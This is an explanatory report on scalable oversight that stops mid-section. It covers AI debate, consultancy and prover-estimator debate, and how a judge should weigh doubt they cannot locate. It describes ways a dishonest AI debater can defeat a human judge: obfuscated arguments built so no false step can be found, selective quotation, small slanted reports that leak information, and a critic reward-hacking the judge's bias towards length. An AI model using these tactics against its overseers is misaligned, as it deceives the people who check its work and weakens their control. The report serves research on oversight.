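# Weighing an overseer's suspicion when the overseer cannot say which step of an argument is wrong

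## A judge who doubts an argument but cannot say where it fails

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their overseers could not have produced themselves. The overseer, or judge, may be a person or a weaker AI model, and often has little evidence except an argument that the stronger system supplies. Suppose a judge reads a 20-step argument of this kind, finds every step passable, and still thinks the conclusion is wrong. Anyone designing an oversight method has to decide how much, if at all, that doubt should count against the argument.

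A judge can coherently doubt an argument without knowing which step is wrong. If the conclusion depends on all 20 steps, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. But people also doubt good arguments because the subject is unfamiliar or the conclusion is unwelcome.

The judge could settle the matter by redoing the work, but usually can't. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. Anyone verifying a single answer independently would have to read the records. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent chooses among plausible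 options at many points, and its instructions leave out some of the standards it must meet, so even an expert would find the result very hard to judge directly. Formal proofs and software tests allow automatic checking in some fields, but much other work has nothing comparable.

The number of arguments to check adds to the difficulty. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), on October 6, 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day.

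### Debate and consultancy

One response is to give the judge an ally as capable as the system under review. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's example is counting the prime numbers below some very large number. One debater, Alice, states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If her overall total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without counting the primes. *Debate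 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a common variant in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it.

Consultancy is debate without an opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories that they could not read. A consultant, who had the full text, argued for one of two answers and could reveal short verbatim quotations. Half the time, the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer. The judge asked questions and decided when to stop. With human experts, judges reached the right answer in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model may learn only to sound truthful.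 It also resembles ordinary use, since someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer usually faces one model and no opponent, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

Bob's move in the prime-counting game is a located objection, in which the objector names the step, premise or passage that is wrong. The judge of the 20-step argument has only an unlocalized suspicion, meaning that the judge thinks the argument is probably wrong but cannot name the faulty step. In a debate, the opponent may be able to turn that suspicion into a located objection, whereas a judge in a consultancy has to do so alone.

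A protocol could ignore the judge's suspicion until someone locates the fault. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an existing debate protocol that works this way. The opponent may stop the debate at any round and dispute that round's claim, which the verifier then checks. If the opponent never does, the verifier accepts the completed argument's answer. At the other extreme, the judge's suspicion could be enough to reject the argument. Between these extremes, a protocol could treat suspicion as evidence of limited strength, which lowers the judge's confidence or leads to escalation, a response short of rejection such as a second judge, a longer check or a demand for more detail.

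### What may lie behind the doubt

Before choosing a rule, it helps to separate four situations that a judge might describe in the same words.

The judge may have only a feeling that the argument is wrong. The feeling could come from long experience with similar arguments or from a dislike of this one's conclusion, and the judge may be unable to tell which. Other people can't examine the feeling, but they can record how often the judge's feelings turn out to be right.

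A global objection, unlike a hunch, gives a reason why the argument must fail somewhere, such as a counterexample to its conclusion, but does not name the faulty step. Take the old conjecture that in every polyhedron the number of vertices, minus the edges, plus the faces, equals 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. If that solid counts as a polyhedron, any proof of the conjecture is faulty, and a judge can know this without reading the proof. Other people can check the count, which makes a global objection much better evidence than a hunch, even though a rule that requires the objector to name the faulty step would reject both.

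McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* uses a similar distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. Rebutting defeaters are reasons to think a belief is false, and undercutting defeaters are reasons to think its grounds don't support it. A counterexample is a rebutting defeater, while an objection that identifies a faulty step is usually an undercutting one, since a bad proof may still have a true conclusion.

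Sometimes a particular step is wrong but nobody has found the error yet. OpenAI's three withdrawals were due to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two dependent papers. A reader who distrusted the first manuscript on October 6, without knowing why, would have been right, and there was a specific error to find. A judge's doubt and an error in the argument are separate facts, and either can occur without the other. The time needed to find an error also matters, since in an obfuscated argument even a capable opponent who knows that a flaw exists may be unable to find it.

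Lastly, an argument may mislead even though no single step is wrong. Li and colleagues mention an agent that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then chooses the most surprising one to analyse. Every figure in the resulting paper may be correct. Michael and colleagues met the same difficulty in their consultancies, where 52% of the judges' mistakes they reviewed involved a failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whose quotations were genuine but left that evidence out. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that a debater can choose among acceptable statements to convey information about another question, with little effect on its chance of winning. They are also concerned about debates that end in the correct verdict, where a rule about rejecting false conclusions would not help.

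It is unfair to ask the judge to point to the bad step when no stated step is bad, but sometimes the missing step can be supplied. Gregory Currie, writing on the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, discusses counterexamples that defeat a theorem without refuting any stated premise of its proof. The proof must then depend on a hidden lemma, an unstated assumption that the counterexample refutes. The subgroup paper has such a lemma too, roughly "the authors did not pick this comparison for its result". Once someone writes it down, an objector can point to it. But someone has to think of it first, and a suspicion that the judge cannot tie to any step may be the only reason to look for it.

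### Hits and false alarms

The worth of a suspicion depends partly on how often the judge also suspects good arguments. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe decisions made on uncertain evidence, has terms for this. Suppose a judge reads 100 arguments, 20 of them flawed, and reports only whether each one seems wrong.

| | Judge suspects a flaw | Judge does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
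| Flawed arguments | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound arguments | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of flawed arguments that the judge suspects, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that the judge suspects, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. The six flawed arguments that the judge did not suspect are misses. (Elasky and colleagues call accepting a wrong answer a false positive; here it is called a miss.) The judge suspects flawed arguments much more often than sound ones, but 16 of the 30 suspicions still fall on sound arguments because there are four times as many of them.

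Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the judge separates flawed arguments from sound ones. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. This judge's d′ is 0.52 − (−0.84), or about 1.4. A judge whose suspicions were unrelated to whether the arguments were flawed would score zero.

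The criterion is how readily the judge says "flawed", regardless of how well the judge can tell flawed arguments from sound ones. A second, warier judge might suspect 17 of the 20 flawed arguments and 30 of the 80 sound ones. This judge catches more flawed arguments than the first but also raises 14 more false alarms, and d′ is again about 1.4. The extra hits come entirely from a lower criterion. Telling a judge to be more careful could have the same effect without improving the judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad.

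Michael and colleagues' results give a rough idea of real values. When GPT-4 played the consultant, judges chose the right answer in 87% of the sessions where it argued for the wrong one, and in 74% of the sessions where it argued for the right one. If we treat the judges' choices as verdicts on the consultant's case, the hit rate is 87% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, for a d′ of about 1.8. These figures come from only 76 sessions, and they mix vague doubts with cases in which the judge caught the model in a plain lie. Dishonest human consultants were better at deceiving and fooled the judges 40% of the time, for a hit rate of 60%. The rates therefore depend on the arguer's skill as well as on the judge.

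### What each rule has going for it

Requiring a judge to say which step is wrong protects true arguments from the judge's prejudices. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will sincerely doubt a correct account of how the United States restricted the market for them. Participants chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. If their initial disbelief had settled the matter, the debates could not have corrected it. Naming the step also gives the other side a specific objection to answer.

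If a vague doubt were enough for rejection, an AI critic that gains from making the judge uneasy would also have an incentive to learn to produce such doubts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which a critic with no constraints on its turn quickly came to dominate by producing long-winded text that exploited the judge's bias towards length.

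A judge's failure to find the flaw proves little when the arguer is far more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A rule that accepts whatever the judge cannot refute rewards persuasive skill. Rejecting on suspicion puts the burden on the system that wrote the argument, which is best able to write a clearer one. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is similar. An argument loses if it depends too delicately on its parts, even if nobody has shown which part is false, and an honest arguer needs only one sturdier version to win. However, that protocol rejects arguments based on a calculation, which is a much stricter test than a judge's unease.

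One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. Elasky and colleagues argue that, in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This is a good reason to set a low bar for rejecting answers in training. It is a weaker reason when people need the answer itself, because a false alarm can then mean discarding a correct diagnosis or a sound proof.

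The table supports giving the judge's suspicion an intermediate weight. The judge suspects flawed arguments three and a half times as often as sound ones, so ignoring the suspicion wastes information, but rejecting every suspected argument would throw out 16 sound ones to stop 14 flawed ones. The likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (here 3.5), is the natural starting point for deciding how far the doubt should move the judge. Protocols can also allow objections that are more specific than a hunch but don't name an error. In the design by Li and colleagues, the opponent may either dispute a sub-claim or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to small mistakes. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 published papers support her claim, and that a majority is enough, Bob can win by pointing out that the argument is fragile because one bad paper would overturn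 it. He doesn't have to say which paper is bad or show that the argument is wrong.

Escalation takes time, and it can also lead a judge to reject a true claim. Zhang and colleagues study a review in which a person puts a series of checks to a model and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may answer badly or the person may slip. If there is a 98% chance that both do their part correctly in each round, their result guarantees a true claim only about a 67% chance of surviving 20 rounds. A judge who answers every vague doubt with another round of questions will therefore reject some sound arguments, each time because of a specific but mistaken objection.

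## Debates that make the objector name a faulty step, and arguments built to defeat them

The prime-counting game is an example of recursive debate, in which the debaters keep splitting the disputed claim until what is left is small enough for the judge to check. The judge rules only on that last claim, and that ruling decides the debate. Because the opponent must choose which part to dispute in every round, recursive debate is about as strict as a method can be in requiring an objector to say which step is wrong.

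### Halving a computation ten times

Irving and colleagues describe a version for long computations. Suppose Alice reports the final state of a program that runs for 1,024 steps, and Bob thinks the report is false. Both agree on the starting state and on the rule for taking a single step. Alice must first give the program's state after step 512. If that midpoint is wrong, the first half contains an error, and if it is right, the second half must contain one, because 512 correct steps from a correct midpoint would have led to the correct final state. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice gives the state at its midpoint, and Bob chooses again. His first choice leaves 512 steps in dispute, his second leaves 256, and his tenth leaves one. The judge carries out that one step and sees who is right.

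Doubling the length of the computation adds one round to the debate but doesn't add to the judge's final task, so a computation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

Alice also gets an objection that she can answer. If Bob said only that the final state looked wrong, she could do little except repeat that it was right. Naming a step also commits him to a single objection. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the objector says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. If the lemma is sound, the objector loses and can't go on to attack other lemmas.

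A narrow dispute also helps a person reward the models accurately during training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which one AI system, the coder, writes a large change to a program and a second system reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function, and the reviewer disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version. A person can look up the version and reward the right system without reading the change.

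*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which human debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading, so it introduced structured rounds. In each round, each debater makes two to four short claims and objects to the other's, and the next round is about one disputed objection. An argument stands if the other debater cannot point out a flaw in it.

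### Knowing that there is a flaw but not where

The halving game works only if Bob can tell which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues' theoretical result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always do this. Barnes and colleagues soon found a case where a debater could not, when Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Without friction it must, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

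The honest side had a good objection, of the kind this report calls global. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might find the perpetual motion argument simpler and more compelling. They did not want to rely on that, because the judge would have to compare the overall strength of two large arguments, and they expected such comparisons to work less well in fields the judge does not understand.

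Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated argument problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Alice claims, falsely, that it has no prime factors smaller than itself. She picks a number X and offers two subclaims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Bob can prove that at least one of these two claims is false, because quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. To say which one, he would have to know something about where the factors are. If he could always pick a false half, he could find a factor in about 2,048 rounds of halving, but factoring such a number is hard enough to protect secret messages. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she only has to choose X so that both halves look equally likely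 to contain one. Bob has to guess, and once he picks a range with no factor, everything Alice still has to defend is true.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice. Bob might persuade the judge that errors in a proof about primality tests are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. The judge could then treat the lack of a known error as good evidence for Bob's argument and poor evidence for Alice's. They worried more about arguments where the judge could not see such a difference.

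Their construction works for any false claim F. Alice chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell. She asserts both A and "if A, then F". In formal logic, an if–then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of Alice's two assertions is false, and neither debater knows which.

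She defends each assertion in the same way, with the help of two more even-chance statements, B and C. This gives the argument four leaves, the claims at the ends of its branches:

- 1.1: If B, then A.
- 1.2: If (if B, then A), then A.
- 2.1: If C, then (if A, then F).
- 2.2: If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F).

The first two leaves together imply A, and the last two together imply "if A, then F". Exactly one of the four is false:

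| A | B | C | False leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

In the first row, for example, C is true and "if A, then F" is false, so leaf 2.1 is false. The other three leaves are true. If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 75% chance of being true, but the argument as a whole cannot be sound.

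Alice can keep splitting for as long as she likes. Ten rounds produce 1,024 leaves, one of them false. Bob found the error in the 1,024-step computation in ten choices because he knew which half to choose each time. In the logic argument he has to guess, so his chance of ending at the false leaf is 1 in 1,024. A few more errors would not help him much, since each random choice loses about half of those that remain. With 16 false leaves scattered among the 1,024, his chance is still only 1 in 64.

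### The physics debates

In ordinary language, the method is looser. The arguer looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. After enough repetitions, an arguer with a false answer has accumulated many false but plausible assumptions, which make almost anything easy to defend.

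Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, obfuscated arguments could be built for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. There seemed to be no easy way to find the flaws without checking every subquestion and answer in the argument tree.

The honest arguments were also large. One honest tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded, and another had more than 20 with only one branch followed to a leaf. The debaters barely disagreed at the leaves, where their probabilities differed at most between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. For example, a careful judge who is 97% sure of a true statement is closer to the dishonest debater's 96%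 than to the honest debater's 100%.

These experiments show that people can write obfuscated arguments, but not how often such arguments win. Barnes and Christiano give no success rates, and the trees came from a small group working on a few puzzles. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that nobody had tested this systematically. AI models may also be better than people at this kind of argument. However, a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests that obfuscation may often be difficult, because the arguer has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves without contradicting itself. This is easy with prime factors but may not be in other problems.

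### Why the judge cannot tell them apart

The judge sees a long argument. One debater says that a flaw is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other says that there is probably a flaw somewhere. If the argument is sound, every step the judge checks will be correct, but almost all of them will also be correct if it is obfuscated.

If the judge trusts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw, Alice wins with her argument about RSA-2048. If the judge instead rejects any argument that the opponent doubts, a dishonest Bob can defeat every long true argument by saying he is sure there is a mistake but can't find it, which are the same words an honest Bob would use.

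The judge could do better by knowing how likely Bob was to find any flaw that existed. Suppose 20% of such arguments are flawed, and Bob has searched this one and found nothing. If he finds 90% of existing flaws, the chance that this argument is flawed falls from 20% to about 2%. But if he had time to check only 50 of the 1,024 leaves, he had about a 5% chance of finding a single false one, and finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 19%. Barnes and Christiano's problem arises when the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent should have found a flaw by now. The honest debater may not know whether the opponent should have, or may know it only from an intuition formed by seeing many examples.

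Perhaps the judge could distrust long arguments. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. The judge would then have good reason to bet against the conclusion, even while having good reason to believe each step.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, is a similar puzzle. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. These beliefs all seem reasonable, but they cannot all be true. One common answer is to think in degrees of confidence. A person can consistently be 99% sure of each of 100 statements and only 37% sure that they are all true.

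The author's admission in the preface is an unlocalized suspicion, but it provides very little information about this particular book, because the author could have written it for any book of that length, including one with no mistakes. Likewise, a judge who doubts every 100-step argument because it has 100 steps will doubt sound ones as often as flawed ones, so the doubt has a likelihood ratio of 1. Length should affect how likely the judge thinks a flaw is before reading the argument. A suspicion is further evidence of a flaw only if the judge has it more often about flawed arguments than about sound ones of similar length.

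The 37% figure also depends on the steps being independent. If all 100 steps rest on one assumption and are right or wrong together, the chance that they are all right is 99%. If exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step still has a 99% chance of being right, but the chance that they are all right is zero. Alice's logic argument has this second pattern. A judge can therefore have an accurate probability for each step and still have no idea whether to believe the conclusion.

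An expert might recognise that an argument is obfuscated. One reader suggested to Barnes and Christiano that the honest debater should then start a new debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the expert could always make the case. The expert might have only a sense, from having solved many physics problems, that one approach will get messy and another feels cleaner. If the expert can't explain that suspicion to the judge, the obfuscated argument can still succeed.

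In that situation, the expert's doubt may be good evidence, and the debate leaves it out. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more claims than they can support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts shorten the reasoning, and the expert may trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument. Barnes concluded that debate probably works poorly for supervising knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data, which is how large AI models acquire much of their knowledge.

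### Pinning down words and inferences

Some flaws are hard to locate because the arguer keeps changing what a term means. In one debate about an iceberg, a debater argued that when trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice together with the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could adopt the meaning that made that step true.

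Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the debater, taken from the moment it made a statement, about what the statement meant, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack. If copies answer consistently, the opponent can attack the step that is false under that meaning. If they don't, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can copy an AI model this way, but human debaters had to use substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier point. Cross-examination makes debate more powerful in theory, but it doesn't solve the obfuscated argument problem. Even if Alice commits to an exact meaning for every word in her argument about RSA-2048, Bob still won't know which half is false.

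An argument can also be misleading even when every step is true. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made true claims within that framework. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a meta-debate question to each round about which answer is better, given that round's questions and answers. A debater who accepts every claim but not the conclusion can dispute that question as if it were another step, but still has to explain what is misleading about the argument.

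They also changed how debaters give probabilities. Bob might think that each of Alice's two claims about RSA-2048 has a 50% chance of being true. A judge who treats the claims as independent would calculate a 25% chance that both are true, but Bob knows that they can't both be true. So debaters now give each probability conditional on the arguer's earlier answers. Bob can say that the first claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the second has no chance if the first is true. For the four leaves of the logic argument, he would say 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, in order.

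Conditional answers let Bob state exactly what he suspects without knowing where the flaw is. But a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities about a sound argument, and the judge would still have to find out whether they were justified. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, also has the opponent assign probabilities to the steps, but requires the arguer to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

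### Testing whether the arguer could know

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to challenge Alice without finding her mistake. Alice claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of RSA-2048. Bob multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, the judge has evidence that Alice can't answer questions of this kind and was bluffing about RSA-2048.

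The judge can check this evidence, although it doesn't show which of Alice's claims is false. But Bob has to produce problems that he can answer and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. This is too hard for some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so that it is very hard to recover. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". That answer would count against Alice only if Bob's problem was about as hard as the original, and the researchers had not found a useful way to make that condition precise.

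### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it. Bob can find any false step by going through them all, which takes roughly as much work as it took Alice to produce them. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, so for a long legal contract, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences.

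After training, the developers would use no human judgments. They would trust the first model's output unless the second model pointed out a flaw. Trusting an argument because nobody has found a flaw in it was a bad rule for obfuscated arguments, but it is reasonable here if the second model is trained well, because that model should then find any flaw that exists.

A debate without recursion requires Alice to write everything out. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps that make sense to an AI system, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check. In a recursive debate, Alice would write the plan and expand only the step that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000 steps. Without recursion, she has to write a million. For the change to a large program, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.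 Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the models must be able to produce reasoning that people could check with enough time and care, and call this a key limitation of their results. A model that has learned a very efficient shortcut may have no explanation of manageable length.

Barnes and Christiano had already observed that anyone who can check that many steps may not need a complicated debate. Both sides could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for errors.

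### Accepting only arguments that can survive mistakes

If Alice can't write everything out and Bob can't find the flaw, Bob can still check steps at random. This works well when a false conclusion needs many false steps. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob can check a random paper from the ones she counts and has at least a one in four chance of catching her, without suspecting that paper in particular. Repeating the debate makes her chance of escaping detection as small as anyone wants.

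When every step has to be right, a single false step among n spoils the conclusion, and a random check finds it with probability 1/n. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can get around this if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. Suppose an argument splits each claim into two parts that must both be true, and repeats this ten times, producing 1,024 leaves. By their formula, a checker has to examine at least 922 of them to be right 95% of the time both when the argument is sound and when it isn't. Queries made by Bob, the honest opponent, count towards that total, so having him search doesn't help unless he already knows something about where the flaw is.

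In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite earlier work by others on a similar limit for systems with no opponent. If a result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. They still prefer systems without an opponent because debate assumes that two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, which may not be true. Barnes and colleagues, for instance, told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can check a single model by sampling its answers if the result would survive a small fraction of wrong ones. They suggest that many tasks could meet this condition through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

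The judge can use these results to decide how much to worry when an opponent can't find a flaw. If a modest number of random checks turn up nothing, that is good evidence for the conclusion of a robust argument but very weak evidence for the conclusion of a fragile one. The judge can therefore reasonably ask for a more robust argument before anyone has found an error, although there may be no such argument for some true conclusions.

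### When every step is acceptable

Checking steps at random doesn't help if every step passes. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 for simulations that involve chance. Suppose Alice has to report a typical result of 100 coin tosses, and she reports 100 heads. Heads is plausible for any one toss, so Bob has no single toss to dispute, yet the chance of the whole sequence is 1 in 2^100. Bob could win by pointing to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues did not think a revealing statistic like this would always exist.

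Holland and colleagues study a subtler version in which the debater's answer is also correct. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not part of the question. Many true pieces of evidence would establish that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater can choose the ones that suggest poor maintenance.

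Their mathematical model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgments, in which the claim open to challenge in each round is a probability. Even an honest debater can only estimate these probabilities, so the rules have to allow some error. A dishonest debater uses that allowance to shift every report slightly in the same direction. Each report is close enough to the correct value to survive a challenge, but the judge learns more about the other question as the number of rounds grows.

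Holland and colleagues respond by also letting the opponent challenge a run of recent reports. The judge compares those reports with human judgments and averages the differences, which exposes a steady bias because honest errors tend to cancel. Over 100 rounds, this test can detect a bias one tenth as large as the smallest error the opponent could challenge in a single round. The opponent can therefore object that the debater has been biased in one direction for the last 100 rounds, without claiming that any one report broke the rules. Settling this objection takes more work, because the judge has to check every round in that stretch. The test also catches only a consistent bias, since biases in opposite directions cancel too.

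## Prover-estimator debate: spreading doubt over the steps as probabilities

In the recursive debates described so far, an honest Bob who knows that Alice's argument is wrong can still lose because he can't find the mistake. Prover-estimator debate gives that task to Alice. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part of the argument is true. Alice, the prover, has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. This is the most developed formal method for letting a suspicion count against an argument when the person who holds it can't say which step is wrong.

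*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one huge function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. In the halving game, the reviewer would have to guess where a bug is. In prover-estimator debate, he can give low probabilities to the claims that the parts work, and the programmer has to pick a probability that is too low.

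### The rounds and the rewards

In the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrects an error in the 2025 original, a debate has d rounds. A number ρ, fixed in advance, controls how fast the rewards grow and how fragile an argument Alice can use.

Alice begins by answering the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

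1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a rule that both sides accepted beforehand works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
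5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

Step 4 tests whether Bob is consistent. Suppose he gave the claim a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. If Alice said that 30% was too low, she gains an average of 0.5 times that round's weight. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses.

After the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between that decision and Bob's probability, again depending on the direction she predicted, and Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the weights are 1/256 for the opening answer, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the three rounds, and 1 for the judge's decision.

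The judge therefore rules on one small claim at the end. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't tailor it to the debate. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's simplified description, the judge also checks in each round whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his earlier one. The judge never assesses the argument as a whole, and the judge's suspicion of it doesn't affect the outcome. Only Bob's doubt does, and he has to express it as consistent probabilities.

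### One false step in ten

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim no chance of being true, so Alice gets nothing for her opening answer. He then gives each subclaim a 1/10 chance of being false and adds that exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent, since one subclaim is false in every case they allow, which makes the claim false too.

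Alice now has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In a one-round debate, the judge then rules on that subclaim. If Alice says Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. It is also zero if she says 90% is too high.

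Repeating the trick doesn't help Alice. If she splits her chosen subclaim into ten parts, one of which is false if the subclaim is, Bob gives each part a 1/100 chance of being false. Alice then gains 0.01 ninety-nine times in a hundred and loses 0.99 the other time, so she gains nothing on average, even though Bob never finds the false step.

The same example shows why the 2026 correction matters. In the original protocol, Alice could challenge Bob's conditional probability for a step, given the draw's results for the earlier steps. If the draw marks the first nine subclaims true, Bob's conditional probability for the tenth is zero, because he believes that one of the ten must be false. But the tenth subclaim is true nine times out of ten, so Alice could say that zero is too low and usually gain a full point, even though she can't defend her argument. Three of the paper's co-authors found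 this error and fixed it in the July 2026 version. Alice now challenges Bob's overall probability for the tenth subclaim, which is 90% whatever the draw produced.

### How thinly Bob can spread a false doubt

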